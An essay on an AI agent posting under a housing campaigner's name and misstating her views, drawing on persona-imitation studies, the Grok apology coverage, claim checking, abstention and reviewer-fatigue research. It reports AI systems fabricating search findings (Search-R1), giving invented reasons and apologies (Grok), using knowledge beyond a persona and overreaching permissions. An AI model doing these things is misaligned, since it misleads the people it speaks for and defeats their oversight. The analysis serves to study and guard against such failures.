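A press officer who is right no more often than the agent may still be the safer choice. Okafor can ask her why she wrote something, discover that she misread a speech, and expect her to remember the correction. The agent can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe what led to the post. Okafor can dismiss either of them, but the press officer has a job to lose, so she will probably take more care beforehand.

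Defenders of the agent can answer that these incentives haven't made human deputies very accurate. Congressional aides' careers depend on serving their members well, and over 80% of those Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed rated constituents' opinions or messages as very or extremely important to their advice. They still badly misjudged those opinions. Relatives presumably care even more about getting a patient's wishes right, and they are wrong about a third of the time. Being able to question a deputy is more useful after an error, when Okafor needs to find out what went wrong and whether it will happen again.

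The number of statements is a more serious problem. Suppose the press officer puts out 100 statements a year and gets 20 of them wrong. An agent that posts every four hours puts out about 2,190 a year, so even at 95% accuracy it makes about 110 errors, or two a week. When c is 9b, the threshold rule still favours the agent, because its accuracy is above the 90% threshold and the press officer's 80% is below it.

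But the rule assumes that each error does the same harm and leaves the value of the other posts unchanged. Followers who see Okafor contradict herself twice a week may stop believing the accurate posts too, which would lower b for all of them. An agent's errors may also share a cause, such as a single wrong line in USER.md, so that the agent repeats the same false position for months. If Okafor noticed, she could fix them all by correcting the file.

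Okafor could avoid much of this by having the agent post less. At 100 posts a year and the same 95% accuracy, it would make five errors, and fewer if it published only the posts most likely to be right. With two posts a week, she might have time to read each one before it goes out.

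## Does a convincing voice show that the views are right?

Until Okafor reads every post herself, her followers have to decide whether to believe the posts mostly by their voice. That used to be a fair test because few people could imitate her well and fewer had any reason to, so a post that sounded like her almost certainly came from her and gave her opinion.

Her agent sounds like her whether or not it has found the relevant record. With the illustrative values in the rough formula, it misstates her views in 3.6 of every 50 posts, but it writes all 50 in her voice, so her followers can't use the voice to spot the wrong ones. Real agents might do better, because an agent that has picked up someone's manner has probably seen a lot of that person's writing and may have picked up some opinions too.

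### Moltbook agents and their owners

Luo and colleagues looked for resemblances between 10,659 Moltbook agents and their owners by comparing the agents' posts from the site's first week with up to ten recent posts by each owner on X. They measured the same 43 features for each agent and owner, ranging from the share of capital letters to the rate of words about cryptocurrency. For each feature, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the owners and their agents come in exactly the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

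Agents correlated significantly with their owners on 37 of the 43 features. The medians below cover every feature in a group, including those without a significant correlation.

| Group | What the features measure | Significant features | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Words about crypto, AI, trading and so on | 5 of 6 | 0.101 |
| Style | Capital letters, post length, pronouns | 16 of 18 | 0.077 |
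| Feeling | Positive, negative and emotional words | 10 of 12 | 0.064 |
| Values | Moral and political words, and a rating of political leaning | 6 of 7 | 0.043 |

These correlations are small, partly because the typical owner contributed only eight posts and the typical agent two. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which one person's style on two platforms correlated at only about 0.10 to 0.15, so 0.077 is stronger than it looks. The agents also resembled their own owners in particular. When the researchers reassigned agents to owners at random 10,000 times, the real pairs matched more closely than the random ones on all 37 features. Some owners may have been writing the agents' posts themselves, but the result held for at least 32 of the 37 features after the researchers dropped the accounts that looked most human-run.

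Values come last in the table, but this is weak evidence that agents copy how people talk better than what they believe. For each of the five lists of moral words, the typical owner and the typical agent used none of the words, which left very little to correlate.

A more basic problem is that counting words doesn't reveal positions. "Cap the rents this year" and "A rent cap would shrink the supply of flats" would score about the same on any list of housing words. A post arguing that a cap protects tenants and one arguing that it harms them might both count towards the moral value of care. Luo and colleagues raise this objection to a political measure they left out of their main analysis, which recorded whether people mentioned the same politicians, not whether they agreed about them. The objection also applies to most of the measures they kept.

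Luo and colleagues come closest to comparing opinions when they use the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the political leaning of each owner's and each agent's posts. The correlation between owners' and agents' scores was 0.061 across all pairs, but Moltbook has little political content. Both the owner and the agent showed a clear leaning in only 29 of the 10,659 pairs, and the correlation among those was 0.676. That is encouraging, but 29 pairs is very few, and Luo and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive only. Political leaning is also a coarse measure. A rater would probably place both Okafor and her agent on the left, even though they disagree about rent caps. A direct test would be to ask the owner about each opinion in the agent's posts.

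A rank correlation also misses errors that all the agents share. Suppose three owners score −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale of how positive their posts are, and their agents score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though every agent scores 0.4 higher than its owner.

The Moltbook agents showed this kind of shift. On a scale from −1 to 1, they averaged 0.447 and their owners 0.129. The agents used words of joy over three times as often as their owners, and words of anger about a third as often. Luo and colleagues note that this fits the positivity other researchers have found in language models. Part of the difference may also come from comparing a week-old site for agents with X, where people complain a lot. Okafor's followers could forgive an over-cheerful post about volunteers. But if she thinks a council plan is too little, too late,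 and the agent calls it a promising start, the change in tone misstates her view.

Luo and colleagues scored how closely each agent matched its owner within each of the four groups, then checked whether pairs with a close match in style also had a close match in values. The two were only weakly correlated, at 0.102. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an agent with an above-average match in style has about a 53% chance of an above-average match in values, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Longer samples would probably raise the 53% figure, but on this result, a follower who notices that an agent has Okafor's style exactly right has learned almost nothing about whether it has her values right.

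A good likeness also doesn't show that the owner put much effort into setting up the agent. About half of the agents had no public bio, which is a rough sign that nobody had configured them in detail, and 33 of the 37 correlations held up among those agents alone.

### What models copy well and badly

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides imitation into six abilities, three concerned with what a person says and three with how they say it. The benchmark gives a model some of a person's past messages and a new message to answer. The people are users of a Chinese microblogging site, users of the messaging app Telegram, and characters from eight novels. In one version of the test, the model picks the person's real reply from four options. In the other, it writes its own reply, and GPT-5 compares that with the real one.

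Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the multiple-choice version, averaging 76.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models did worse when they had to write the replies themselves. GPT-5 tried to match their replies to the real ones, with three decoys in each set, and succeeded only 48.5% of the time with the best model's replies. GPT-5 also scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the best average was 2.13. A 3 means the reply kept the person's opinion but lost some of the reasoning or style, and a 2 means it went badly wrong on opinion, reasoning or style. These models are all more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

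Du and colleagues present the six abilities in charts, and their written summaries of the charts don't agree.

| Ability | What it involves | Introduction and analysis | Abstract and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion consistency | Repeating an opinion the person has already stated | Among the best | Weak, in the conclusion |
| Memory recall | Referring to something an outsider wouldn't follow | Among the worst | Weak, in both |
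| Logical reasoning | Giving reasons, if the person usually does | Not singled out | Not singled out |
| Lexical fidelity | Using the person's own catchphrases | Among the best | Not singled out |
| Persona tone | Reproducing habitual sarcasm or exaggeration | Among the worst | Not singled out |
| Syntactic style | Reproducing unusual sentence patterns | Not singled out | Weak, in the abstract |

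The introduction matches the detailed discussion of the charts, so it is probably more reliable. Memory is the only ability that every summary lists as weak. When Du and colleagues published the work at a conference in 2026, the abstract again listed sentence patterns and memory.

If the introduction is right, models do well on catchphrases and opinions but badly on sarcasm and shared history, so they aren't simply good at manner and bad at substance. "Opinion consistency" here covers only replies that repeat an opinion already present in the person's history, and Du and colleagues explicitly exclude new opinions on new topics. They tested something like whether an agent given the committee transcript can repeat Okafor's objection to rent caps. Her agent had no transcript, and the transcript doesn't mention an exemption for new buildings anyway, so the result on opinions doesn't count in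 her agent's favour.

Du and colleagues' example of a consistent opinion is looser than their definition. A microblog user wrote about watching a show for the actor Huang Zitao, whose acting the user thought was great. In a later reply, the same user wrote about watching for Liu Tao, whose acting the user said kept getting better. This looks more like a habit of following favourite actors than a consistent opinion.

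The scores may also mix opinion with style. The instructions for the Telegram version of the multiple-choice test are to choose by writing style, tone and habits of expression. A model can therefore get full credit on an "opinion" question by recognising the person's punctuation alone.

The weakness on tone could matter to Okafor, who ends most of her posts with a jab, because a model that reproduces sarcasm badly may also misread it. If one of the twenty examples had read "Cap the rents, then. That'll get the builders out of bed", an agent that took it literally would have concluded that she supports rent caps.

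### Why readers believe a post

Readers have trouble catching these errors. Three annotators tried 50 of the Chinese microblog questions and could study the user's earlier replies. On average they picked the real reply 64% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5 on the same 50. Even the experts on Daniel Dennett's work picked out his answers only about half the time.

Readers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to warn them that an AI wrote a post. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) cites research from 2023 showing that people can't reliably detect AI-generated language, and that a well-tuned system can produce text that readers find more natural than human writing.

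A chatbot can sound right and still be wrong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The results impressed human raters, but the models had picked up ChatGPT's style without much of its accuracy. Those models are long obsolete, and they were trained to match another model's knowledge, not a person's opinions. Still, Okafor did something similar when she gave her agent twenty finished posts and none of the thinking behind them.

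Length can also mislead readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Okafor's posts are too short for this to matter much, but her agent also replies to people. A three-paragraph reply on how a rent cap would help families on the waiting list could easily persuade a follower that she had thought hard about it.

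Accurate details can make a misstated opinion more believable. A follower who looks up the waiting list and finds that it contains 4,100 families may believe the next sentence without checking it. Agents often have private details too. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the Moltbook agents had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, sometimes about health or finances. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do this. If Okafor's agent mentioned her bad knee in a post about broken lifts, an old friend would have good reason to think she wrote it.

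Andersson and Elmqvist mention design workshops on AI copies of managers, which found that a more faithful copy may unsettle people. But the workshop participants knew they were discussing copies, while Okafor's followers don't know Okafor has one.

### Grok's suspension and Grok's apology

Readers also trust a statement because of the account it comes from. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network, X. In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account. When the account returned, users asked why it had been suspended, and Grok replied that the suspension came after it had accused Israel and the US of genocide in Gaza. According to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), its other explanations included technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and incorrect answers that users had flagged. X gave no official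 reason. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

Musk was probably right about that. Unless someone puts the moderation record into the model's input, the model can only produce a plausible reason, and in this case there were several. The answer about Gaza was specific and referred to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations and Amnesty International, but none of those references could explain why X had suspended an account. Users exposed the guesswork by asking more than once. Okafor's followers could easily try the same test on her agent, although consistent answers may still be guesses.

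South China Morning Post's *Musk's Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza 'genocide' claims* presented one explanation for the suspension as fact. The line under the headline said that an update had loosened Grok's filters and that its blunt answers had then triggered flags for hate speech. But the article itself, a news agency's report, said that Grok's explanations conflicted and that nobody had given an official one.

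A few months later, the press made a bigger mistake over an apology that Grok wrote on request. In late December 2025, Grok generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls after a user asked for it. Another user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and Grok wrote one that expressed deep regret and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that when someone asked for "a defiant non-apology" instead, Grok wrote one telling anyone who couldn't handle innovation to log off.

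Many news outlets treated Grok's contrite replies much as they would a company statement, although xAI's only response to Reuters was an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies". *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) collects the headlines. Newsweek said that Grok had apologised, Reuters attributed an account of "safeguard lapses" to Grok, and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the issue. *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) lists similar coverage by The Hill, The Guardian and several local television stations.

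Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) was more careful. It put "apology" in quotation marks and explained that a user had asked for it and that xAI hadn't posted it. Even so, its opening sentence said Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. Reuters later changed its headline.

The claim that xAI was reviewing the problem was an unsupported attribution by the definitions applied to Okafor, because xAI had published nothing to support it. It may also have been false. Techdirt quotes a review in which Wired, several days later, counted at least 90 new images from Grok of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes.

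Lorenz quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who has some sympathy for reporters who asked xAI for a comment, were brushed off, and had only Grok's reply to print. But Molloy argues that writing "Grok says" led readers to believe that someone at xAI had identified the fault and was dealing with it. The note didn't imitate anyone in particular, but it was enough to convince readers that it sounded like a standard corporate apology and came from the company's chatbot.

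Okafor's agent differs from a company's chatbot, mostly in ways that make it harder for readers to spot a mistake. It posts under her name, whereas Grok posts under its own, which lets a careful reader ask whether Grok's words are the company's. Anyone can prompt Grok in public, and reporters could read the request for an apology in the thread, but Okafor's followers can't see the instructions, files or search results that led to a post. They also know her voice, so a good imitation is more persuasive to them than it would be to a stranger. Okafor has an advantage over xAI in that people can't normally order her agent to apologise on her behalf, but they can still influence it because it reads their posts before it writes.

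### Three explanations for one doubtful post

Some readers will have doubts anyway, especially if they know Okafor. Andersson and Elmqvist consider this problem in workplaces, where a "twin agent" represents an absent employee to colleagues. Suppose Okafor's finance manager reads that she wants rents capped this year, and finds it odd. Andersson and Elmqvist offer three explanations:

- The agent's picture of Okafor is incomplete, perhaps because it never read her testimony. They call this a schema gap.
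- The finance manager doesn't know what Okafor thinks. She may have supported rent caps for years without mentioning it at work. They call this an epistemic gap.
- The model made an error, such as inventing a view or giving in to a persistent commenter. They call this a model artifact.

The post would look the same in each case, so the finance manager can't tell whether to distrust the agent or revise their opinion of Okafor. An incomplete picture and a model error correspond roughly to the lookup and default explanations of why agents misstate people's views. The reader's own ignorance is a separate problem, and it can make an accurate post look wrong. The list could also include a case in which Okafor hasn't decided, so there is no view to get wrong.

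People can usually learn when to distrust an AI tool. Someone who uses a program to predict deliveries will find out which ones arrived late, and may notice that the program does badly in snow. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that colleagues can't learn this about a twin agent, because they have no independent way of knowing what the absent person thinks. They call the boundary between its reliable and unreliable answers "structurally unlearnable".

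"Unlearnable" seems too strong for a workplace. The finance manager can ask Okafor on Monday, and after a dozen such conversations would have a fair idea of where the agent goes wrong. But Andersson and Elmqvist give a good reason why these conversations may not happen. It is easy to tell a program that it has made a mistake, but questioning Okafor's agent can feel like questioning Okafor, who is also the boss. How often colleagues would keep quiet is unknown, because the argument comes from discussions during the design of a simulated workplace, not from watching people use one. Most of Okafor's followers can't ring her, so for them "unlearnable" is close to the truth.

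Andersson and Elmqvist propose that the agent label relayed statements and inferred ones differently, and show the source of a relayed statement. A general notice that an AI wrote the post wouldn't help the finance manager much, because the agent could be passing on Okafor's own words or guessing. A post about the supply of flats could carry the line "From Ruth Okafor's evidence to the housing committee", with a link to the transcript. A post about the exemption would need something like "Ruth hasn't commented on this. Her assistant's guess." They also want colleagues to have an easy way to raise doubts with the real person.

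If the finance manager could see the source, they could check what the agent had read and whether it supported the post. They could then tell fairly often whether the agent had lacked a document or misread one. If the source turned out to be a speech in which Okafor had endorsed rent caps, the finance manager would also learn that Okafor held a view they hadn't known about.

A label's reliability depends on what applies it. A model can label a guess as a quotation, or cite a real document that doesn't support the claim. Ordinary software can reliably confirm that a quotation appears word for word in a file, but paraphrases need more elaborate automated checks. Even a correctly labelled quotation can be out of date, as Dennett's early writing on machine beliefs was by the end of his career. Labels also easily disappear when someone posts a screenshot.

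Another drawback of labeling inferred statements is that few people would want their account to publish guesses about their opinions, marked as guesses. This may turn out to be useful, because if Okafor had to choose between posting "her assistant's guess" and posting nothing, she would probably post nothing, or take a minute to tell the agent what she thinks.

Andersson and Elmqvist regard impersonation as a failure, and want a twin agent to represent someone without passing for them. Okafor could apply this to her account by letting the agent use her voice only for things she has said, and having it write everything else in plain prose. If her followers knew the rule and the agent followed it, a dry post that starts with a number and ends with a jab would again be decent evidence of her opinion.

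## Can a misstatement be caught before it is published?

Okafor's followers can't reliably pick out the wrong posts, so someone has to stop those posts before they are published. Rules like Sadki's about where the agent must look before it writes prevent some errors. Software can also compare each opinion in a draft with Okafor's record, or she can read the draft herself. She can also test the agent before she lets it post.

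### Checking a draft claim by claim

Suppose Okafor has saved her testimony, speeches and email where the agent can search them, and it drafts this post:

"There are 4,100 families on the waiting list, and a rent cap would leave them fewer flats. The council should sell the old bus depot to a builder. If it must have its cap, it could at least exempt the new blocks."

The software first splits the draft into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. The second sentence becomes "Ruth Okafor thinks a rent cap would reduce the supply of flats". The claim has to include her name because the software is checking whether she holds the opinion, not whether it is true. The number of families, 4,100, is an ordinary factual claim to check against the council's figures.

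The software then searches her record for passages on each claim and keeps their dates. A language model reads the passages and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

| Claim about Okafor's view | What the search finds | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rent cap would reduce the supply of flats | Testimony from two years ago makes the same point | Supported | Publish |
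| The council should sell the depot | A speech from three years ago agrees, but last month's email to her board wants the council to keep the land and lease it | Contradicted | Delete |
| Any cap should exempt new buildings | The testimony covers caps but not exemptions | Not addressed | Ask her |

The agent publishes the first two sentences and asks Okafor about the exemption. The post no longer includes the jab, and that may be the first thing she notices.

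The depot claim passes if the search returns only the speech, so the software needs every relevant passage, not just the best match. But the newest passage isn't always the right one to follow. If Okafor was only thinking aloud in the email, the agent should ask her which view she holds now.

This check would have stopped the original post in favour of rent caps even without the transcript. None of Okafor's twenty old posts endorsed a cap, so the check would have marked the claim "not addressed". A model can easily overlook a missing document while writing, but the check starts from a particular claim and searches for support. If most misstatements come from failed lookups, the check should therefore work well even with an incomplete record. It would also interrupt Okafor often. With the earlier illustrative values, nine posts in 50 are guesses, so she would have to answer nine questions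 to prevent 3.6 errors.

The check looks weaker if the model's own opinions cause the misstatements, because a model also assigns the labels. A model that associates housing charities with support for rent caps may label a sarcastic remark about the caps as support. If only Okafor can say what she thinks, the software handles the exemption claim correctly, but it will still approve an opinion she has dropped without telling anyone.

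### How often the steps go wrong

Splitting a text into claims seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made sense only in context. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary advice, had mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 segments, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly. Such a shift could matter more for Okafor, since "a cap would hurt tenants" and "a cap could hurt tenants" are different positions.

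*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) recommends copying claims word for word, so that the software doesn't correct a claim before checking it. But a copied sentence such as "Sell it to a builder" is hard to check alone, because it doesn't say what "it" is. Keeping the original words beside a rewritten claim that supplies the missing context would deal with both problems.

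A checker can approve a longer claim when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a recurring error. If a draft says that Okafor opposes rent caps and wants a subsidy for tenants, but her testimony supports only the first half, the checker may approve both.

These tests used factual material such as biographies, science and geography, not personal opinions. Tools built for facts may discard opinions. The procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores details of time missing from a sentence, which is useful, but its last step revises each claim until someone could verify it objectively. An opinion such as "Sell the depot" might be lost at that step unless the operator changed the step.

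Stance detection, which classifies a text as for or against a named target, comes closer to checking opinions. Stance can differ from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example of calling a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. Stance is harder to detect when it is hinted at or expressed in a reply to someone else, according to *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026). That study found that Jev, a model designed for structured decisions, did about as well as GPT-5.6 on standalone English texts. Okafor's agent also writes replies, and the stance of one like "Quite right" is unclear without the rest of the thread.

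Researchers usually score these systems against other readers' judgement. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), for example, compared models' labels for Reddit posts about data centres with labels from two experts, not with what the posters said they thought. A high score would show that the software can tell when a draft reads as support for a rent cap, but it wouldn't show whether Okafor supports one. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the whole check on a real person's opinions.

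### The arithmetic of a checker

Suppose 7 in every 100 drafts misstate Okafor's views, close to the 7.2% from the rough formula. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of those drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones. All three figures are illustrative.

| | Misstatements | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 7 | 93 | 100 |
| Flagged | 5.6 | 9.3 | 14.9 |
| Published | 1.4 | 83.7 | 85.1 |

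The checker reduces the share of published posts that are wrong from 7% to 1.6%. But 62% of its flags are false alarms, because 93 of every 100 drafts are sound, and even a small error rate on those produces more flags than the checker gets from catching most of the 7 bad ones. With 100 drafts a year, Okafor would get about 15 flags, which she could review in a few lunch breaks. An agent that wrote a draft every four hours would produce about 326 flags a year and still publish about 31 misstatements.

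A real checker might do worse. If it only matched the most sensitive detector of failed searches that Chandradevan and colleagues tried, it would flag about 34 of Okafor's 100 drafts and miss about 2.4 misstatements. This comparison is rough because that detector handled factual questions and used a small model.

The catch rate also depends on how the errors arise. If the agent once wrongly wrote "supports rent caps" in USER.md, and the checker treats that file as part of Okafor's record, the checker will approve every post that repeats the mistake. It should search only what Okafor said or wrote herself.

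A second checker helps if it catches misstatements that the first misses. Two independent checkers that each caught 80% of misstatements would let through 0.28 per 100 drafts, though they would flag about 18 accurate drafts. Two copies of the same model might both miss the same 1.4 misstatements. If the model's default opinions cause many of the errors, checking with a different model could help, but only to the extent that its defaults differ.

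The checker also has to read the search results rather than rely on the agent's account of them. Chandradevan and colleagues tested an agent called Search-R1 with a search tool that refused every request. The agent almost never declined to answer, and in 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

### Testing the agent on fresh questions

Okafor can learn a lot by testing the agent before it publishes anything. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a digital twin on new cases that the real person also decides from comparable information. They would score the twin's agreement with the person separately from the quality of its work, because it can faithfully repeat the person's mistakes or make a sensible recommendation that doesn't reflect the person's judgement.

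A colleague of Okafor's could write 30 questions on subjects the agent is likely to post about. Okafor answers them in files the agent can't open, and the agent answers them separately, with permission to abstain. The underlying model then answers them too, with no information about her. A month later, Okafor answers them again without looking at her first answers.

The colleague reduces every answer to one plain sentence, so that a good imitation of Okafor's voice can't influence the result. Someone who doesn't know where the sentences came from then judges which ones express the same position as her first answers.

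Suppose the agent matches 24 of Okafor's 30 answers, the bare model matches 21 without any of her files, and Okafor herself matches 27 when she answers again. Her files have added only three matches, half the gap between the bare model's score and her own, and with so few questions even that could be luck.

The agent's six mismatches may be more useful than the total because they can help show why it made errors. If the relevant speech was on file and the agent never opened it, better searching should help. If the agent read the speech and still gave the bare model's answer, that default is probably too strong. If Okafor changed her own answer in the second round, she may have had no settled view to match, and the agent should have asked her.

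An agent that answers all 30 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. If an agent gets a fraction *p* of questions wrong, its chance of getting 30 right in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. At *p* = 0.095 that chance is about 5%, the usual statistical cutoff. When there are no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. Okafor would therefore need about 300 questions without an error to bring the limit down to 1%, and few people would be willing to answer that many twice.

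An agent with the 7.2% rate from the rough formula would pass the 30-question test without a mistake about 11% of the time. So the test can reveal a bad agent fairly quickly, but a perfect score isn't enough to show that an agent is good. The test also doesn't measure the influence of the feed unless it includes a realistic one.

### Getting the agent to hold back

An agent would need less checking if it declined to state a view whenever it lacked grounds for it. Role-playing models face a closely similar problem, because they have to stay within what a character could know. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CHARM* with 40 real and fictional characters. Some questions asked directly whether the character knew about something outside their time or world, such as a modern invention. Others asked for a fact about such a thing and offered four answers and a chance to decline.

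| Model | Recognised the limit when asked | Declined to give the fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

The newer models declined more often, but all three frequently answered questions that they had judged, in a separate run, to be beyond the character's knowledge. Han and colleagues also checked whether these were lucky guesses. GPT-5.5 had recognised the limit and then given the correct fact anyway in 519 cases, and in 510 of them it could also supply a fact about the same subject when playing that subject. The model had the information and used it in its answers despite the role.

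*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap when the forbidden information was in the model's input, such as a remark in a language that the character doesn't speak. Most of the open-weight models identified what the character could perceive but still used the forbidden information in most of their replies. Asking a model to write the line as the scene's author, instead of speaking as the character, made little difference, so telling Okafor's agent to act as her ghostwriter may not help much either.

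Both studies tested knowledge rather than opinions, but they fit the claim that a model's training still affects what it says when it adopts a persona. They also suggest that the software could ask "Has Okafor taken a position on this?" as a separate step and block the post if the model answers no. GPT-5.5 recognised the limits of a persona's knowledge about twice as often as it respected them. It is unclear how many good posts this check would block, because the correct answer to every direct question in Han and colleagues' study was no, so a model that always answered no would have scored 100%.

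*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to refuse an unanswerable question, then ask for clarification or name the missing information. *PassiveQA* (2026) also distinguishes between a subject that is absent from the record and one that is present but lacks the necessary detail. An agent that made this distinction would send Okafor a message such as "I found your testimony on rent caps, but nothing about new buildings", which she could answer in a sentence.

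The habit can be fragile, though. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when necessary. Without that instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. An operator who relies on such training should keep the instruction in a file that loads on every run, and delete the line in OpenClaw's default persona about coming back with answers, not questions.

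Some invented answers are also harder to train away than others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a Llama model was trained to refuse questions that had led it to invent answers. It then refused 82% of new questions of the kind where its inventions were unconnected with what it knew about the subject, but only 33% of the kind where they drew on real associations with the subject. A guess that Okafor supports rent caps, based on her running a housing charity, looks like the second kind.

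Telling a model that its search has failed does not reliably stop it from answering. Chandradevan and colleagues found that the wording of the notice mattered a great deal for Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B. A mild warning above the irrelevant passages led to abstention in only 29.2% of cases, while a direct order to abstain led to it in 92.5%. The larger Claude models mostly answered despite such notices. Missing documents alone don't explain this, because a clear notice should then have been enough to make the models abstain.

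### Limiting the topics

Okafor could instead list the subjects on which she has a recorded position and have the software block posts about anything else. On those subjects, the agent should find her record more often. If R, the chance of finding it, rose from 0.8 to 0.95 and the other illustrative values stayed the same, the rough formula would give 0.9 misstatements in 50 posts instead of 3.6.

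The limits need separate testing because a model may ignore them or apply them too broadly. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether 21 single-purpose agents answer questions within their purpose and refuse those outside it, including questions reworded to get past the limits.

A list of topics is a crude check, however. "Rent caps" would be on Okafor's list, so a post about exempting new buildings would pass. If people have to form a view on each new question, a list of topics will keep letting such posts through. A list of positions would be stricter. An entry could read "A general rent cap would shrink the supply of flats", with the date of her testimony and a reminder to ask her again after a year. The agent would become rather repetitive, though many campaigners repeat themselves deliberately. Even on a listed position, the model could by default soften her opposition into mild concern.

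People don't necessarily write good limits for their own agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised agents that sometimes tried to do more than the task allowed. In the first sample, participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than the group with human approval. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Okafor would also find it hard to foresee what the agent might do.

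### Approving every post

Okafor knows her own views, so reading each post before it is published seems to be the surest way to catch a misstatement, but only if she actually reads them. Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' work comes from programming.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published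 these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A person can read and disagree with a post, just as they can with a plan, so Okafor may pay more attention to her drafts than programmers pay to a stream of commands.

Reviewers' attention can also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable, but the study had no direct measure of its quality.

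Reviewers often don't realise they have missed anything. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks in which an agent's code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

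A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Similarly, if Okafor finds a bad post on Monday, she may read the next one, on Wednesday, closely but skim Friday's.

If a system sent flagged drafts to her and she caught only 39% of the 5.6 misstatements that the illustrative checker flags, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with code, 4.8 of the original 7 would still be published. Deleting every flagged draft would leave only 1.4, but it would also remove 9.3 sound posts. She should do much better than 39% with her own opinions, since a sentence endorsing rent caps is easier for her to spot than a bug in someone else's code. But most of the flags will be false alarms, which gives her a reason to start approving flagged drafts without checking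 them.

Somewhat encouragingly, people don't approve everything an AI writes for them, at least when the message carries their name and a mistake could hurt a patient. Several hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients, which a doctor can edit and send. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live trials used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they were given.

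That care takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would writing the reply themselves. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." If the same is true of Okafor's posts, which are only a few lines long, she could save time by writing them herself.

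A colleague could test whether she is still reading the drafts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and watching whether review times shrink while approvals stay level. Once a month, the colleague could plant a draft that praises rent caps, with the software set not to publish it even if she approves it. If she does approve it, she needs fewer drafts or a break from them. Showing the supporting passage beside each claim would also make careful reading faster.

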